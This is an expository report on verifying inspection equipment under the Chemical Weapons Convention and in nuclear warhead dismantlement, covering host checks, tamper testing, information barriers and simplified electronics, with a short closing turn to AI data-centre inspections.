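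Inspectors must be present throughout the check and watch everything the host does. They must do this without unnecessary delay, so a team cannot stall the check by failing to turn up. If the team leader thinks a test might damage an instrument, he has to tell the host's representative, who must take his suggestions into account. The procedure does not give the team leader an explicit veto. If he believes an X-ray will damage a detector and the host disagrees, both can cite the ban on interference, but nobody at the airport has the authority to decide between them.

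Once an item has passed, the host may not keep it off the site, although other rules may limit how inspectors use it there. Challenge inspections, which a member state can demand at any site in another member state, are an exception and have separate rules. According to the UK government, no state has ever requested one.

The host's checks must also fit within a time limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing, and the right to check equipment does not extend that limit. The 12 hours also include the journey and all other formalities. If a plant is nine hours from the airport, at most three hours remain. For a team with 60 items, that leaves an average of three minutes per item, even if officials do nothing else. In three minutes, officials can read a serial number and look at a seal, but they can't examine a computer's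 software, so a sensible host will spend most of its time on the few items that can store or transmit data.

### Inviolable, yet open to inspection

The treaty also makes approved equipment "inviolable", a term from diplomatic law for things that a country's authorities may not search or seize. The host may still check the equipment under paragraph 29, because paragraph 11(d) makes samples and equipment inviolable "subject to provisions contained in this Convention", and paragraph 29 is one of those provisions. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between inspection and inviolability. The 1997 procedure adds that the host's right to inspect is "without prejudice to" inviolability.

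Each rule is therefore subject to the other, at least on paper. In practice, it seems the host may examine equipment only under the agreed procedure. A customs officer can't open a case out of curiosity, and the police can't impound a computer as evidence. The equipment is still inviolable when a team changes planes in a third country, and officials there have no right to check it, because paragraph 29 gives that right only to the country the team will inspect.

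Computers remain a difficult case because a file of notes on the hard disk appears to be both a record and part of the contents of a device. The host may inspect a notebook computer and its software as equipment, but paragraph 11(c) makes the team's papers, correspondence and records inviolable, without the qualification that applies to the inviolability of equipment. Teams sometimes carry out two inspections on one trip, so a notebook computer could arrive in one country with information about a plant in another. Erasing the disk between visits avoids this problem. Otherwise, the better view is probably that the host may check which programs are installed but may not open the inspectors' files.

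In a challenge inspection, the country that demanded it may send an observer, who has most of the inspectors' privileges. The treaty specifically withholds the one in paragraph 11(d), so any equipment the observer carries is not inviolable. The drafters evidently trusted a rival government's representative less than they trusted the Secretariat.

### Excluding an item

If an item fails the check, the host can exclude it but can't confiscate it. The OPCW's procedure requires the two sides to keep it at the point of entry under joint control or joint seal, and the inspection team gets it back when leaving the country. Joint sealing keeps the inspectors from secretly taking the item to the plant and the host from examining it in private. A separate rule applies at departure to equipment that the host believes the inspectors have modified or misused.

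Exclusion can also weaken the inspection. The procedure does not require the host to provide a substitute or allow extra time for a replacement to arrive. A team can manage without a spare camera, but if it loses its only chemical analyser, it may have to ask to use the host's. A dishonest host might therefore exclude a sound instrument on a technicality.

The written record is the main deterrent against excluding equipment on weak grounds. The inspection report has to include every exclusion, the host's reasons for it, any discussion about how to carry out the check, and any other incident during the check. The template for preliminary findings that the UK government reproduces has a place for inspectors to enter the type and identification number of each excluded item. If a host often excluded equipment on weak grounds, the Secretariat could compare the reports.

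Outsiders can't do the same, because inspection reports are confidential. Neither the British guide nor the Secretariat's notices to member states mention an actual exclusion. That is weak evidence that exclusions are rare, since a dispute could be recorded only in a confidential report. The UK government's statement that inspections mostly finish without incident is somewhat better evidence, but it covers only one cooperative country.

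### How national authorities carry out the check

British practice follows the 1997 procedure closely. The inspection team hands over its mandate, which states the purpose of the inspection and refers to a list of equipment that inspectors may use. The escort team's technical adviser and a member of the inspection team then check the equipment against the mandate and the list. They have to break the seals on the bags to do this, and they may apply new ones before the journey to the plant so that it will be visible if anyone opens the bags on the way.

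When inspectors plan to analyse samples, the UK government arranges for their equipment to go straight to the plant, and officials check it there instead of at the airport. The guide gives no reason, but a plant is probably a better place to examine laboratory instruments, since inspectors need a room with power and bench space for them anyway. The drawback for the host is that the equipment most able to reveal trade secrets is already on the company's premises when officials first look at it. The 1997 rule on exclusion assumes that a rejected item stays at the airport, so at a plant the two sides would have to agree on somewhere else to lock it up.

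The relevant part of *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority, reproduces the OPCW's general guidance for hosts. Under this guidance, officials should find a suitable room at the airport and arrange for the team to pass quickly through customs. They should check that the seal on each container is intact and that serial numbers match the information from the Secretariat. Anything they exclude stays in the host's custody under joint seal and lock.

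The time limit is harder to meet in India than in Britain because teams may land farther from the plant. The UK has six designated airports, from Southampton to Edinburgh, and a team usually lands at the one closest to the plant. According to India's National Authority, every team enters through Delhi, wherever the plant is. The inspection notification helps save time because it lists the equipment that the team will carry or send as cargo. Before the plane lands, officials can compare the models with earlier notices and decide which items to examine more closely.

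Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, the head of the country's Chemical Weapons Convention Office can certify in writing that the OPCW has approved an item for use in an inspection. A court then accepts that the item was approved unless someone proves otherwise, so a company cannot contest evidence merely by demanding proof that the instrument was on the list. The certificate does not show that the instrument's readings were correct. The Act also requires officials to use their powers consistently with Australia's obligations under the Convention, so they have to respect the limits in paragraph 29.

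The US government's commentary on the treaty interprets the law and does not describe what officials do at the airport, so one cannot safely infer from it how thoroughly American escorts look inside an instrument or whether they have ever excluded one.

### What the check can reveal

On arrival, the host compares an item with its approved description, so how well the check works depends on what is wrong with the item.

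| Problem | What could reveal it | Why the host might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that is not on the list or that the Secretariat never announced | The make and model, compared with the list and the notices | A generic entry on the list may cover many products |
| A lookalike in place of the Secretariat's own item | Serial numbers, seals and authentication documents | Someone may have forged them well |
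| Altered software on a genuine item | A hash recorded during advance study | The host may have no reference, or the device may report falsely on itself |
| A hidden function in every unit of an approved type | Taking a unit apart during advance study | The item matches its documents in every respect |

The check is most useful against simple problems. It would probably catch a personal camera that an inspector had packed by mistake, or a similar model that a thief had left in place of an instrument. A good forgery is harder to spot in three minutes, but the forger would have to copy the item, its serial number, its documents and its seals. The inspectors standing beside the official also know their own equipment.

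These checks can miss a hidden function that is present in every unit of a model. Suppose a manufacturer builds a notebook computer whose internal software secretly keeps a copy of everything the user types. The Secretariat buys it in good faith, announces the model and attaches the correct documents. At the airport, the serial number matches and the seals are intact. If the host recorded a hash of the software from another unit, that hash will also match, because both computers have the same hidden function. A more careful comparison would only make the host more confident that the notebook was a genuine example of its type.

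By testing the notebook, officials can confirm that it starts, runs the approved programs and emits no radio signal while they watch. They can't rule out a hidden function that begins a day later or when someone presses a certain combination of keys. To find one, a specialist would have to take a unit apart, read its software and look for anything that the approved functions don't explain. That could take weeks, and the specialist might still miss the function.

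The host also compares the equipment with documents that the inspectorate wrote. This works well if both sides are worried that an outsider, such as a thief or a foreign intelligence service, will tamper with a case in transit, but it offers little protection if the host suspects the Secretariat, which could attach genuine documents to an instrument it had altered. A host with that suspicion would do better to prevent the instrument from carrying anything away from the site.

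## Using the equipment on site, borrowing the host's, and leaving

Inspectors can take an instrument that passes the airport check to the plant, but they might not be free to use it everywhere there. On 16 May 1997, two days after it approved the procedure for that check, the Conference of the States Parties adopted the OPCW's *The Use of Approved Equipment During On-Site Inspections* (1997). This decision makes the inspectors' right to use their equipment subject to the treaty, the OPCW's rules on confidentiality and safety, and the facility agreement, if the site has one. A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and a state on how inspections of a particular site will run.

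### Restrictions for secrecy and safety

A facility agreement lets the two sides settle most restrictions before the inspectors arrive. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) has a blank table for them. For each approved item, the two sides enter where or when inspectors may not use it, the reason, and an alternative if the team requires one. The Executive Council was still approving agreements based on this model in July 2021, when it adopted the OPCW's *Facility Agreement Between the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2021) for a site in Seibersdorf, Austria. The completed agreement is in a separate document, so the Council's decision does not show which items Austria restricted.

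A restriction for safety burdens the host more than one for secrecy. When the member states adopted the equipment list in 2010, the OPCW recorded that a safety restriction should lead to an alternative procedure that still achieves the inspection's goal. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) is firmer and requires a host that refuses an activity on safety grounds to provide another way to carry it out. The 2010 understanding on confidentiality does not mention an alternative and only restates that the host must still demonstrate compliance.

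A company can often protect a secret without restricting the inspectors' instruments. The UK government suggests covering sensitive machinery, logging off unrelated computers and turning off displays, but advises companies to do this sparingly because inspectors grow suspicious of a plant that does it routinely.

In a challenge inspection, the two sides negotiate on the spot over the use of equipment inside the site. Under the 1997 OPCW decision, they discuss which types of equipment the team may use, "if any", and how, where and for how long.

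Suppose an inspector on an ordinary inspection wants to photograph the label on a reactor in a room that may contain solvent vapour. A spark from the team's ordinary camera could ignite the vapour. Under the OPCW's *Procedures Concerning the Implementation of Safety Requirements for Activities of Inspectors* (1997), the team leader decides whether to change the plan, but only once the host agrees. The team could wait until the plant has ventilated the room and a gas monitor shows the air is safe. The inspector could leave the camera outside and copy the label by hand. Or a plant employee could take the picture with a camera certified for explosive atmospheres, and the inspectors could ask for another picture if the first did not show what they wanted.

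The certified camera is probably the quickest solution, and the safety rules favour it. If a site's requirements are stricter than the OPCW's, the host must either provide the means to meet them or waive them, so a plant that insists on a certified camera may have to lend one. The inspectors would then depend on the host's instrument instead of their own, and a dishonest host could cite safety to bring this about. The OPCW's requirement for intrinsically safe equipment makes that pretext harder to use, because a host can't reasonably reject a device as a spark risk if it can't produce a spark.

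Inspectors may also have to rely on the host's instruments for their own protection. If both sides agree that the air needs monitoring, the host can supply existing data, take readings with its own equipment, or let the inspectors use theirs in the least intrusive way, for example "on alarm mode". A detector in that mode presumably sounds when the level is dangerous without showing what else is in the air.

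### Borrowing under paragraph 30

Under paragraph 30 of the Verification Annex, the host has to lend equipment only "to the extent it can", and the loans the UK government describes are modest. The government asks companies for a telephone line with international access, a fax line for the team's daily reports to The Hague, and a shredder. If the team plans to analyse samples, it also needs about 20 square metres of laboratory with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. Other paragraphs of the treaty cover communications and working space, so inspectors may not need paragraph 30 for these.

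The host's measuring instruments matter more. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors ask the host to analyse a sample in their presence. They then depend on the plant's instrument and the chemist who runs it. The British guide does not describe inspectors borrowing a scale or flow meter, but they rely on such instruments indirectly when they read the plant's production records or watch staff take stock. The treaty forbids inspectors from operating a facility, so plant staff would normally have to run a scale built into a filling line.

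Both 1998 models let a host list in advance the equipment it is willing to lend, with any conditions and costs. The host updates this list itself, while most other attachments can change only if both sides agree. During the inspection, the team requests items in writing. The form for this in the OPCW model for Schedule 1 facilities has space for the host's approval and for the inspector's comments on the equipment, where the inspector can record a fault such as a scale that reads low. Both sides sign the form.

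Before using a borrowed instrument, the team may confirm that it performs like similar OPCW equipment or, if the OPCW has no equivalent, that it suits the intended purpose. Arrangements are more detailed where a state is destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) calls for agreed procedures to calibrate, test and, where required, tamper-proof the host's monitoring instruments.

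### Testing a borrowed instrument

The 1998 models give inspectors the right to check a borrowed instrument but do not prescribe a method. Ordinary laboratory practice offers several.

Suppose inspectors want to use a plant's own gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer to look for one listed chemical. They could first run a blank, a sample of pure solvent. If the instrument detects the chemical in the blank, the solvent or the machine is contaminated, and a positive result from the real sample would be weak evidence that the chemical was there. They could then run a known standard, a solution they have brought that contains a measured amount of the chemical. If the instrument fails to detect it, a negative result from the real sample would not be evidence that the chemical was absent. Unlike the malathion test, this test would catch the deletion of that chemical's entry from the instrument's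 library. Repeat readings show how much the result varies, and running the standard again after the real sample shows whether the instrument has changed in the meantime.

An operator who knows which vial holds the standard could change a setting between runs. The inspectors can prevent this by labeling the vials only with numbers and not telling the operator which is which. They can also split the real sample and add a known amount of the chemical to one half. If the instrument doesn't detect the chemical in that half, something in the sample or the software is masking it.

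Inspectors could also watch a technician calibrate the instrument, but this helps only if they trust the standard he uses. If the host supplied the standard, it could be wrong in the same direction as the instrument. Comparing the instrument with a second one avoids this problem if the host does not control both. The treaty allows inspectors to send samples to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary, and at least two designated laboratories must then analyse them. British officials treat this as a last resort because anything else in the sample leaves the plant too.

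### A plant scale and reference weights

Suppose the plant in the earlier example, whose scale reads two per cent low, fills 1,000 containers a year with 500 kilograms each. The books show 490 kilograms per container, and someone removes the other ten kilograms before each container leaves. The inspectors ask a plant employee to load the scale in steps.

| Actual load | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 kg |
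| 100 kg | 98 kg |
| 250 kg | 245 kg |
| 500 kg | 490 kg |

The scale reads correctly when empty, so a blank would miss the fault, and repeat readings would give the same wrong figures. Only the known weights reveal the fault. The OPCW requires its own weighing equipment to be accurate to 0.1 per cent of the load at mid-range, or half a kilogram at 500 kilograms on a one-tonne scale. The plant's scale is off by twenty times that, which is enough reason to reject it.

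Trustworthy weights are hard to find. Half a tonne of metal is too much to bring by air, and the plant's own weights are as open to doubt as its scale. If a weight stamped 500 kilograms really weighed 510.2, the faulty scale, which reads 2 percent low, would show 500 and seem accurate. A 10-kilogram weight from The Hague might not reveal the error either. The scale would measure it as 9.8 kilograms, but would show 10 if it displayed only half-kilogram steps.

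The inspectors could solve this with the OPCW's own weighing equipment, which can handle loads of up to ten tonnes. They could weigh a tank of water on it and then have the tank weighed again on the plant's scale. Any heavy object can serve as a reference weight in this way.

Even a perfect result would show only that the scale reads correctly during the test. A host with 48 hours' notice could correct the scale before the team arrived, and last year's books would still show 490 tonnes. Software could also apply the two per cent error only during normal production, so inspectors should pick a filled container from the line without warning and weigh it on both scales. The scale could also display 500 kilograms while the plant's database records 490, which inspectors would catch by comparing the two.

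Testing the scale would not reveal containers that never cross it. To detect those, the inspectors have to check the records again to see whether the plant bought more raw material than 490 tonnes of product required. The suppliers' invoices are useful because they come from companies the host may not control.

### Who holds the instrument

Ownership affects which side has to do most of the checking.

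| Arrangement | Host assurance | Inspector assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate owns and brings the instrument | Depends on advance study, the airport check and control over what leaves | Strong while custody and seals hold |
| The host owns the instrument | Strong, because no foreign device has to enter or leave | Weak, because tests cover only the period when inspectors are watching |
| Both sides hold it under joint lock or seal | Good against secret removal or use, but a hidden function would remain | Good against later alteration, but an earlier fault would remain |

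Joint custody keeps an instrument or a record as it was when the two sides locked it away, so it works best for something both have already checked.

The OPCW model for destruction facilities goes further by having each side watch the other at work. Some monitoring instruments belong to the OPCW but stay in the host's plant. When one needs upgrading or replacing, the host does the work while inspectors observe, and the inspectors may then test it while the host observes. The inspectors may also put tamper-proof seals on it, or install it in a tamper-proof box if the host agrees. This gives both sides more assurance than handing an instrument over, but it takes a lot of staff time. The model is written for facilities where inspectors are continuously present, which is impractical at a commercial plant that they visit once every few years.

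### What leaves the site

Inspectors have to take some information home to report what they found. The treaty gives them and the host up to 24 hours after the inspection to review the preliminary findings. The team must hand over these findings in writing, with a list of samples and copies of any data and other material that it will take away. The host's representative countersigns to show that he has taken note of the document, not that he agrees with it.

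Under the OPCW decision of 1997, the host may also see or copy any information that the team has collected. The OPCW may withhold its system software and its own data only if they are stored where nobody could have hidden the host's information. They must be in read-only memory or on another medium that cannot record, and the Secretariat must have sealed and certified it.

Removable storage makes the final check easier. Once the two sides take the memory card out of a compliant camera and the disk out of a notebook computer, they can concentrate on those few small items. They can release the agreed photographs and findings and erase the rest, as British escorts require for hard drives.

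Erasing data protects the host but destroys evidence that inspectors might need if someone later disputes their findings. As a compromise, the two sides can leave the data in the plant under joint custody, so that neither can reach them alone. The specification for the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer allows this. The OPCW model for Schedule 1 facilities similarly allows confidential documents to stay on site in a "dual control container".

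Such a container needs very good seals if it stays with the host for a long time. OPCW inspectors return to a British Schedule 1 site after two to three years on average, which gives the host more than 17,000 hours alone with the container, over a hundred times the 150 hours in the minimum standard for seals. For digital records, inspectors could also take home a hash, which would reveal a later change even if the seal looked intact.

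### The exit check

The host may check the equipment again at the point of exit, where it can compare serial numbers with those recorded on arrival to see whether the same items are leaving. A missing item deserves as much attention as an unfamiliar one, because an inspector may have left it in the plant, accidentally or deliberately.

Under the OPCW safety policy, a host can ask to keep any health and safety equipment the team used, either for safety or to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. The host must then arrange an immediate replacement. This strongly protects the host against a gas detector that might have stored readings, but it does not cover computers or chemical analysers.

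The OPCW procedures of May 1997 also let the host hold back equipment that inspectors have modified or used for something other than the inspection. The host must have demonstrated the modification or misuse during the post-inspection activities, and its representative must first try to settle the matter with the team leader. If they fail, the item stays at the point of exit under joint control or joint seal until the two sides can resolve the dispute with a representative of the Technical Secretariat present.

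The procedure does not specify what counts as proof, and the best proof may be inside the device. If an inspector has used a notebook computer to copy a company's recipes, the copies are on the computer's disk. A host that insists on erasing the disk before anyone examines it protects the recipes but may lose the evidence that the inspector took them.

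## How nuclear inspectors and hosts have tried to trust the same instrument

A chemical analyser can protect a company's secrets by ignoring them, because inspectors do not need them. With a nuclear warhead, inspectors need to measure the secret itself. They may want to confirm that an object a state is about to dismantle is a warhead, but the radiation that would show this also depends on how much plutonium or uranium the object contains and how its designers arranged the material. The instrument therefore has to measure the secret but report only an agreed answer.

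Even a small amount of data about a warhead can be sensitive. In August 2017, Glaser et al. measured the gamma rays from a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium and reduced the result to 12 numbers. They note that if the object had been a warhead, officials would typically treat even those 12 numbers as highly sensitive. Disclosing such information may also be illegal. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

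### What New START allowed

New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, mostly avoided the problem. Its inspections used neutron detectors to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was *not* nuclear. An honest host risked little, because the object contained no nuclear material. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host's escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres from the weapon and averaged them. An object passed as non-nuclear if its count was no higher than that average plus four times the average's square root. With an average background of 100 counts, an object passed if it gave 140 counts or fewer.

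Even for such a simple device, the annex gave the host much more time than a host has under the CWC. Before the inspecting side first used its detectors, it had to provide one unit of each model for purchase or examination, and the host had 30 days to reply. The inspecting side then brought one to three sets to each point of entry. The host's specialists had up to eight hours to examine them and could partly take them apart, as long as the inspecting side was present and the equipment still worked afterwards. The sets stayed in the host's country, in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting side supplied. When an inspection team arrived, it examined the containers, chose a set and tested it.

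The host could also impound any item it believed could do something unrelated to the inspection, whereas a host under the CWC cannot exclude an approved item for being too capable.

The host supplied the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm the location of a missile silo, so the inspectors needed to know that the receivers gave accurate positions. They tested each receiver at two reference points, one chosen by each side, and then sealed the receivers in a case that the escorts carried to the silo. If the inspectors found the seal broken, they could record this in their report, but the inspection continued.

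The inspectors' tests of the neutron detectors were less demanding. A detector passed if its sensitivity was within 15 per cent of the laboratory value. That tolerance matters little when the question is whether an object emits many neutrons or almost none. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that the procedure included little or no testing for tampering with the counter's software. They expect that a treaty requiring direct measurements of warheads would need much stricter checks.

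### Inside an information barrier

To measure a warhead itself, specialists have proposed a device called an information barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe it as a system that collects and processes sensitive data but displays only a simple result, such as pass or fail. A typical measurement has five steps:

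1. The host places the object, usually in a closed container, near a radiation detector.
2. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
3. A processor counts the pulses of each height to produce a spectrum, which could reveal the warhead's design and must stay inside the device.
4. The processor compares the spectrum with criteria that the two sides agreed beforehand.
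5. A green or red lamp shows the result, and the device keeps no copy of the spectrum.

The criteria can be attributes, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that these have to be broad to avoid revealing classified information. Broad criteria are also easier for a fake to meet. The alternative is a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors chose it at random from deployed weapons. Comparing an object with a template can take minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the template, which is also secret.

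A barrier still requires trust in whoever builds the equipment. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that if the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, it could design the machine to show a green light whenever the host wanted. An inspectorate that builds the barrier could hide a transmitter in it, or memory that stores the spectrum.

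### Who examines the device last

Each side wants to be the last to examine the barrier, but at different times. The host wants the last look before the measurement, because inspectors who can touch the device after the host's check could add a transmitter. The inspectors want the last look after the measurement, to make sure the host did not tamper with the device to turn the lamp green. But by then the device has measured a real warhead and may still contain traces of the spectrum, so the host would rather keep or destroy it. According to Kütt and Glaser, no system has satisfied both sides at once.

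The host's own check makes the inspectors' problem worse, because it gives the host what Vavrek and colleagues call a prime opportunity for tampering, especially if the inspectors are not in the room. They propose that, before handing the detector over, the inspectors put it through a secret series of random settings, such as different voltages and measuring times, and record the output. When the inspectors get the detector back, they repeat the series. The two sets of readings won't match exactly, because radioactive decay is random, but they should agree within the expected statistical variation.

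The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector it had tampered with. In one attack, the altered software duplicated about ten per cent of the detected gamma rays during the hours when an inspection was due. A host could then remove ten per cent of the nuclear material from each warhead and still pass. The attack changed only a software library that the analysis program used, so the program's own hash would have stayed the same. The test detected both kinds of tampering the team tried. It could still miss a fault that appears only at a setting the inspectors did not choose, and it requires the host to give the device back. Malicious code could also delete itself after the measurement, so the team suggests running the second series before the measurement as well, if the treaty allows it.

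Choosing at random from identical units is a way round the host's reluctance to give back a device that has measured a secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the inspectors supply several copies of an instrument. The host takes apart all but two, destroying them in the process, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Supplying more copies makes it less likely that a doctored one survives. The same idea could work for inspectors if the host built the instruments. The inspectors could pick one for the measurement and take another home to dismantle, which the host could allow because that unit had never been near a warhead. The choice has to be unpredictable and made after the last opportunity to alter the units. Even then, random choice offers little protection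 if every unit has a fault that specialists can't find by taking one apart.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to guard its equipment against tampering for longer than chemical weapons inspectors do, because the equipment often stays at nuclear plants between visits. According to Vavrek and colleagues, its inspectors leave instruments in locked cabinets and rely on tags, seals and video cameras to show whether anyone has interfered with them.

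### Building a barrier together

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency's inspectors to check plutonium from nuclear weapons. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the two countries needed a new system because the agency's normal safeguards dealt with peaceful nuclear material. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, the inspectors were to check three attributes behind an information barrier: whether the object contained plutonium, the plutonium's isotopic composition and its mass.

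American researchers built a more ambitious version that measured six attributes. In Kütt and Glaser's account, four computers collected data from the detectors and a fifth combined the results. To be sure of this barrier, a host or inspector would have had to check all five computers and their software. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, counts 98 joint events held by the three parties over the six years. But these events did not produce a widely accepted barrier.

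The UK and Norway began to develop a simpler barrier in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. Secrecy was a practical problem from the beginning, because the British could not let their Norwegian partners learn anything useful about a weapon. They used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of plutonium. In the exercises of 2008 and 2009, a cobalt source represented an "Odin class" nuclear weapon belonging to an invented country, Torland (UK government, 2012).

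The first British-Norwegian prototype only detected whether cobalt-60 was present. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and used a small microcontroller of a kind found in hobby electronics. The project published its software and circuit diagrams.

Joint design gives both sides a full description of what the barrier should contain, which neither gets from a finished product that the other side supplies. They still have to check that the actual unit matches the design. Because the exercises used cobalt, they were a better test of how people from two countries work with a barrier than of whether it could protect a real warhead's secrets.

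### A processor from the 1970s

A team at Princeton University built its first barrier in 2015 around a modern circuit board that ran Linux. The software was open, but the board included proprietary chips that the team could not fully examine. For the second version, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a current processor has billions.

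The barrier records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the count in each range, *M*, with the count in the template, *T*, using a standard statistical test:

χ² = the sum of (*M* − *T*)² / *T* over the 12 ranges

If the template has 20,000 counts in one range, an object that gives 20,100 adds 0.5 to the total, and one that gives 21,000 adds 50. The host and the inspectors would agree beforehand on the largest total they would accept. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the old computer performed about as well as a modern detector system.

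Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for using old chips. A slow processor leaves little room for hidden software, and nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. The second reason applies only to chips that are actually old, and a manufacturer still makes the 6502. A buyer would need to prove a chip's age or check its transistors, which is feasible because it has so few. The prototype also has more recent parts, including a high-voltage module that the team would like to replace with simpler components. It can also save spectra to a floppy disk, which is useful in the laboratory but unacceptable to a host with a real warhead.

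Equipment might also be easier to authenticate if projects shared a common, heavily tested set of hardware and software, as Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021) suggest in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*. They note that most projects have used their own. With a shared set, more people would look for faults in the same equipment, but any fault they missed would affect every inspection that used it.

### Measuring without a processor

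Another approach hides secret information about the warhead before it reaches any electronics. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) summarises a method of this kind developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A beam of X-rays passes through the warhead and then strikes a metal foil whose contents only the host knows. The detector records radiation from the foil, which depends on both the warhead and the foil, so a single reading does not reveal the warhead's composition. If the host uses the same foil for a genuine warhead and for the object under inspection, matching readings from several angles suggest that the two are the same.

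*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) likens such a reading to a hash, because it is useful only when compared with another reading. But unlike a hash, the reading changes only slightly if the warhead is slightly thicker, so an inspector learns a little more about the warhead's shape from each additional reading.

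Fichtlscherer and colleagues show that this can add up by reconstructing an object from a limited number of noisy measurements, each a single number. Their model covers symmetrical objects and leaves out the foil, so it does not show that inspectors could reconstruct a warhead under the full method. It still suggests that a host should limit how many angles inspectors may measure, but inspectors want more angles so that a fake is less likely to pass.

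In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed that a similar method could work with neutrons. Their system, like other early versions, recorded a full spectrum digitally, so the host still had to worry about a computer. In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues replaced the computer with a circuit of about 500 simple parts, mostly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, which a technician can see and test one by one.

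Their circuit times and counts neutrons. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons through the object, and the fastest arrive first. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most in a uranium weapon, absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons for four millionths of a second around that moment and discards the rest. In a separate run, it counts them during a later period when uranium has no such effect. The result is the first count rate divided by the second, and it falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases. A row of lights shows the counts. Only 15 of the circuit's 500 parts carry the raw signal.

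The team tested whether the circuit could tell highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference of about six times the combined measurement error. This is strong evidence that the circuit can distinguish two very different metal plates. The team has not yet tested it on plutonium, on a realistic warhead shape or on fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. The reported result uses data from only the two days when the neutron generator was stable.

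Across these projects, the electronics that process the secret data have become much simpler.

| Barrier | What it checks | Electronics that process the data |
|---|---|---|
| American system for the Trilateral Initiative | Six attributes | Five computers |
| Second UK-Norway prototype | Ratio of two plutonium isotopes | One small microcontroller |
| Princeton, 2015 | Match with a template | A modern processor and a reconfigurable chip |
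| Princeton, 2019 | Match with a template | A processor with 4,237 transistors |
| MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026 | Match with a template | About 500 separate parts and no processor |

### Why nobody can vouch for a modern chip

This retreat from modern electronics stems from a recurring finding in the nuclear literature that no accepted method can prove a complex chip has no hidden functions. Kowitt and colleagues write that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors, each about 50 billionths of a metre across, citing a 2015 review of warhead verification by Yan and Glaser. They also claim that such parts are too small for X-ray imaging, but the source they cite is a medical imaging textbook, which is weak support because laboratories have sharper X-ray instruments than hospitals do.

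The finding also comes from fewer independent sources than there are papers. Glaser worked on the 2015 review and helped design the Apple IIe barrier. He and Kütt had already called trust by both sides at once a "fundamental unresolved challenge" in their 2017 slides, *Vintage Verification*. They and Kowitt's team each propose a simpler device, so they have some interest in stressing how hard modern chips are to check. Vavrek's team works on testing complex systems instead of replacing them, but it also agrees that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control".

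Governments and laboratories have tried for about thirty years to build an information barrier that both a host and an inspector would accept, and Kütt and Glaser know of none that would be accepted for a real warhead. This record does not prove that checking a modern chip is impossible. Politics may explain part of it, because Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an arms control agreement with another state.

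The usual approach is to reduce how much has to be proved about the instrument. A simple circuit leaves fewer places to hide a fault, but it does not rule one out. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They also haven't worked out how to check the detector, the cables or the power supply. Because their circuit has no software, measuring something new means physically changing the parts.

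Redundancy can help where a device is too complex to check fully. Two processors from different manufacturers can do the same calculation, and a false result will show up as a disagreement unless both contain the same fault or someone has altered both. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya combines redundancy with minimal parts in a design for AI clusters. But redundancy protects inspectors from false readings better than it protects the host from leaks, because a second device can't undo a leak from the first. To prevent leaks, the host has to control everything that leaves the device, which is much easier when the only output is a green or red lamp.

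## What an AI cluster changes

As of late November 2026, no agreement appears to give outside inspectors the right to bring their own equipment into an AI data centre. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents of the United States and China ended a September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections.

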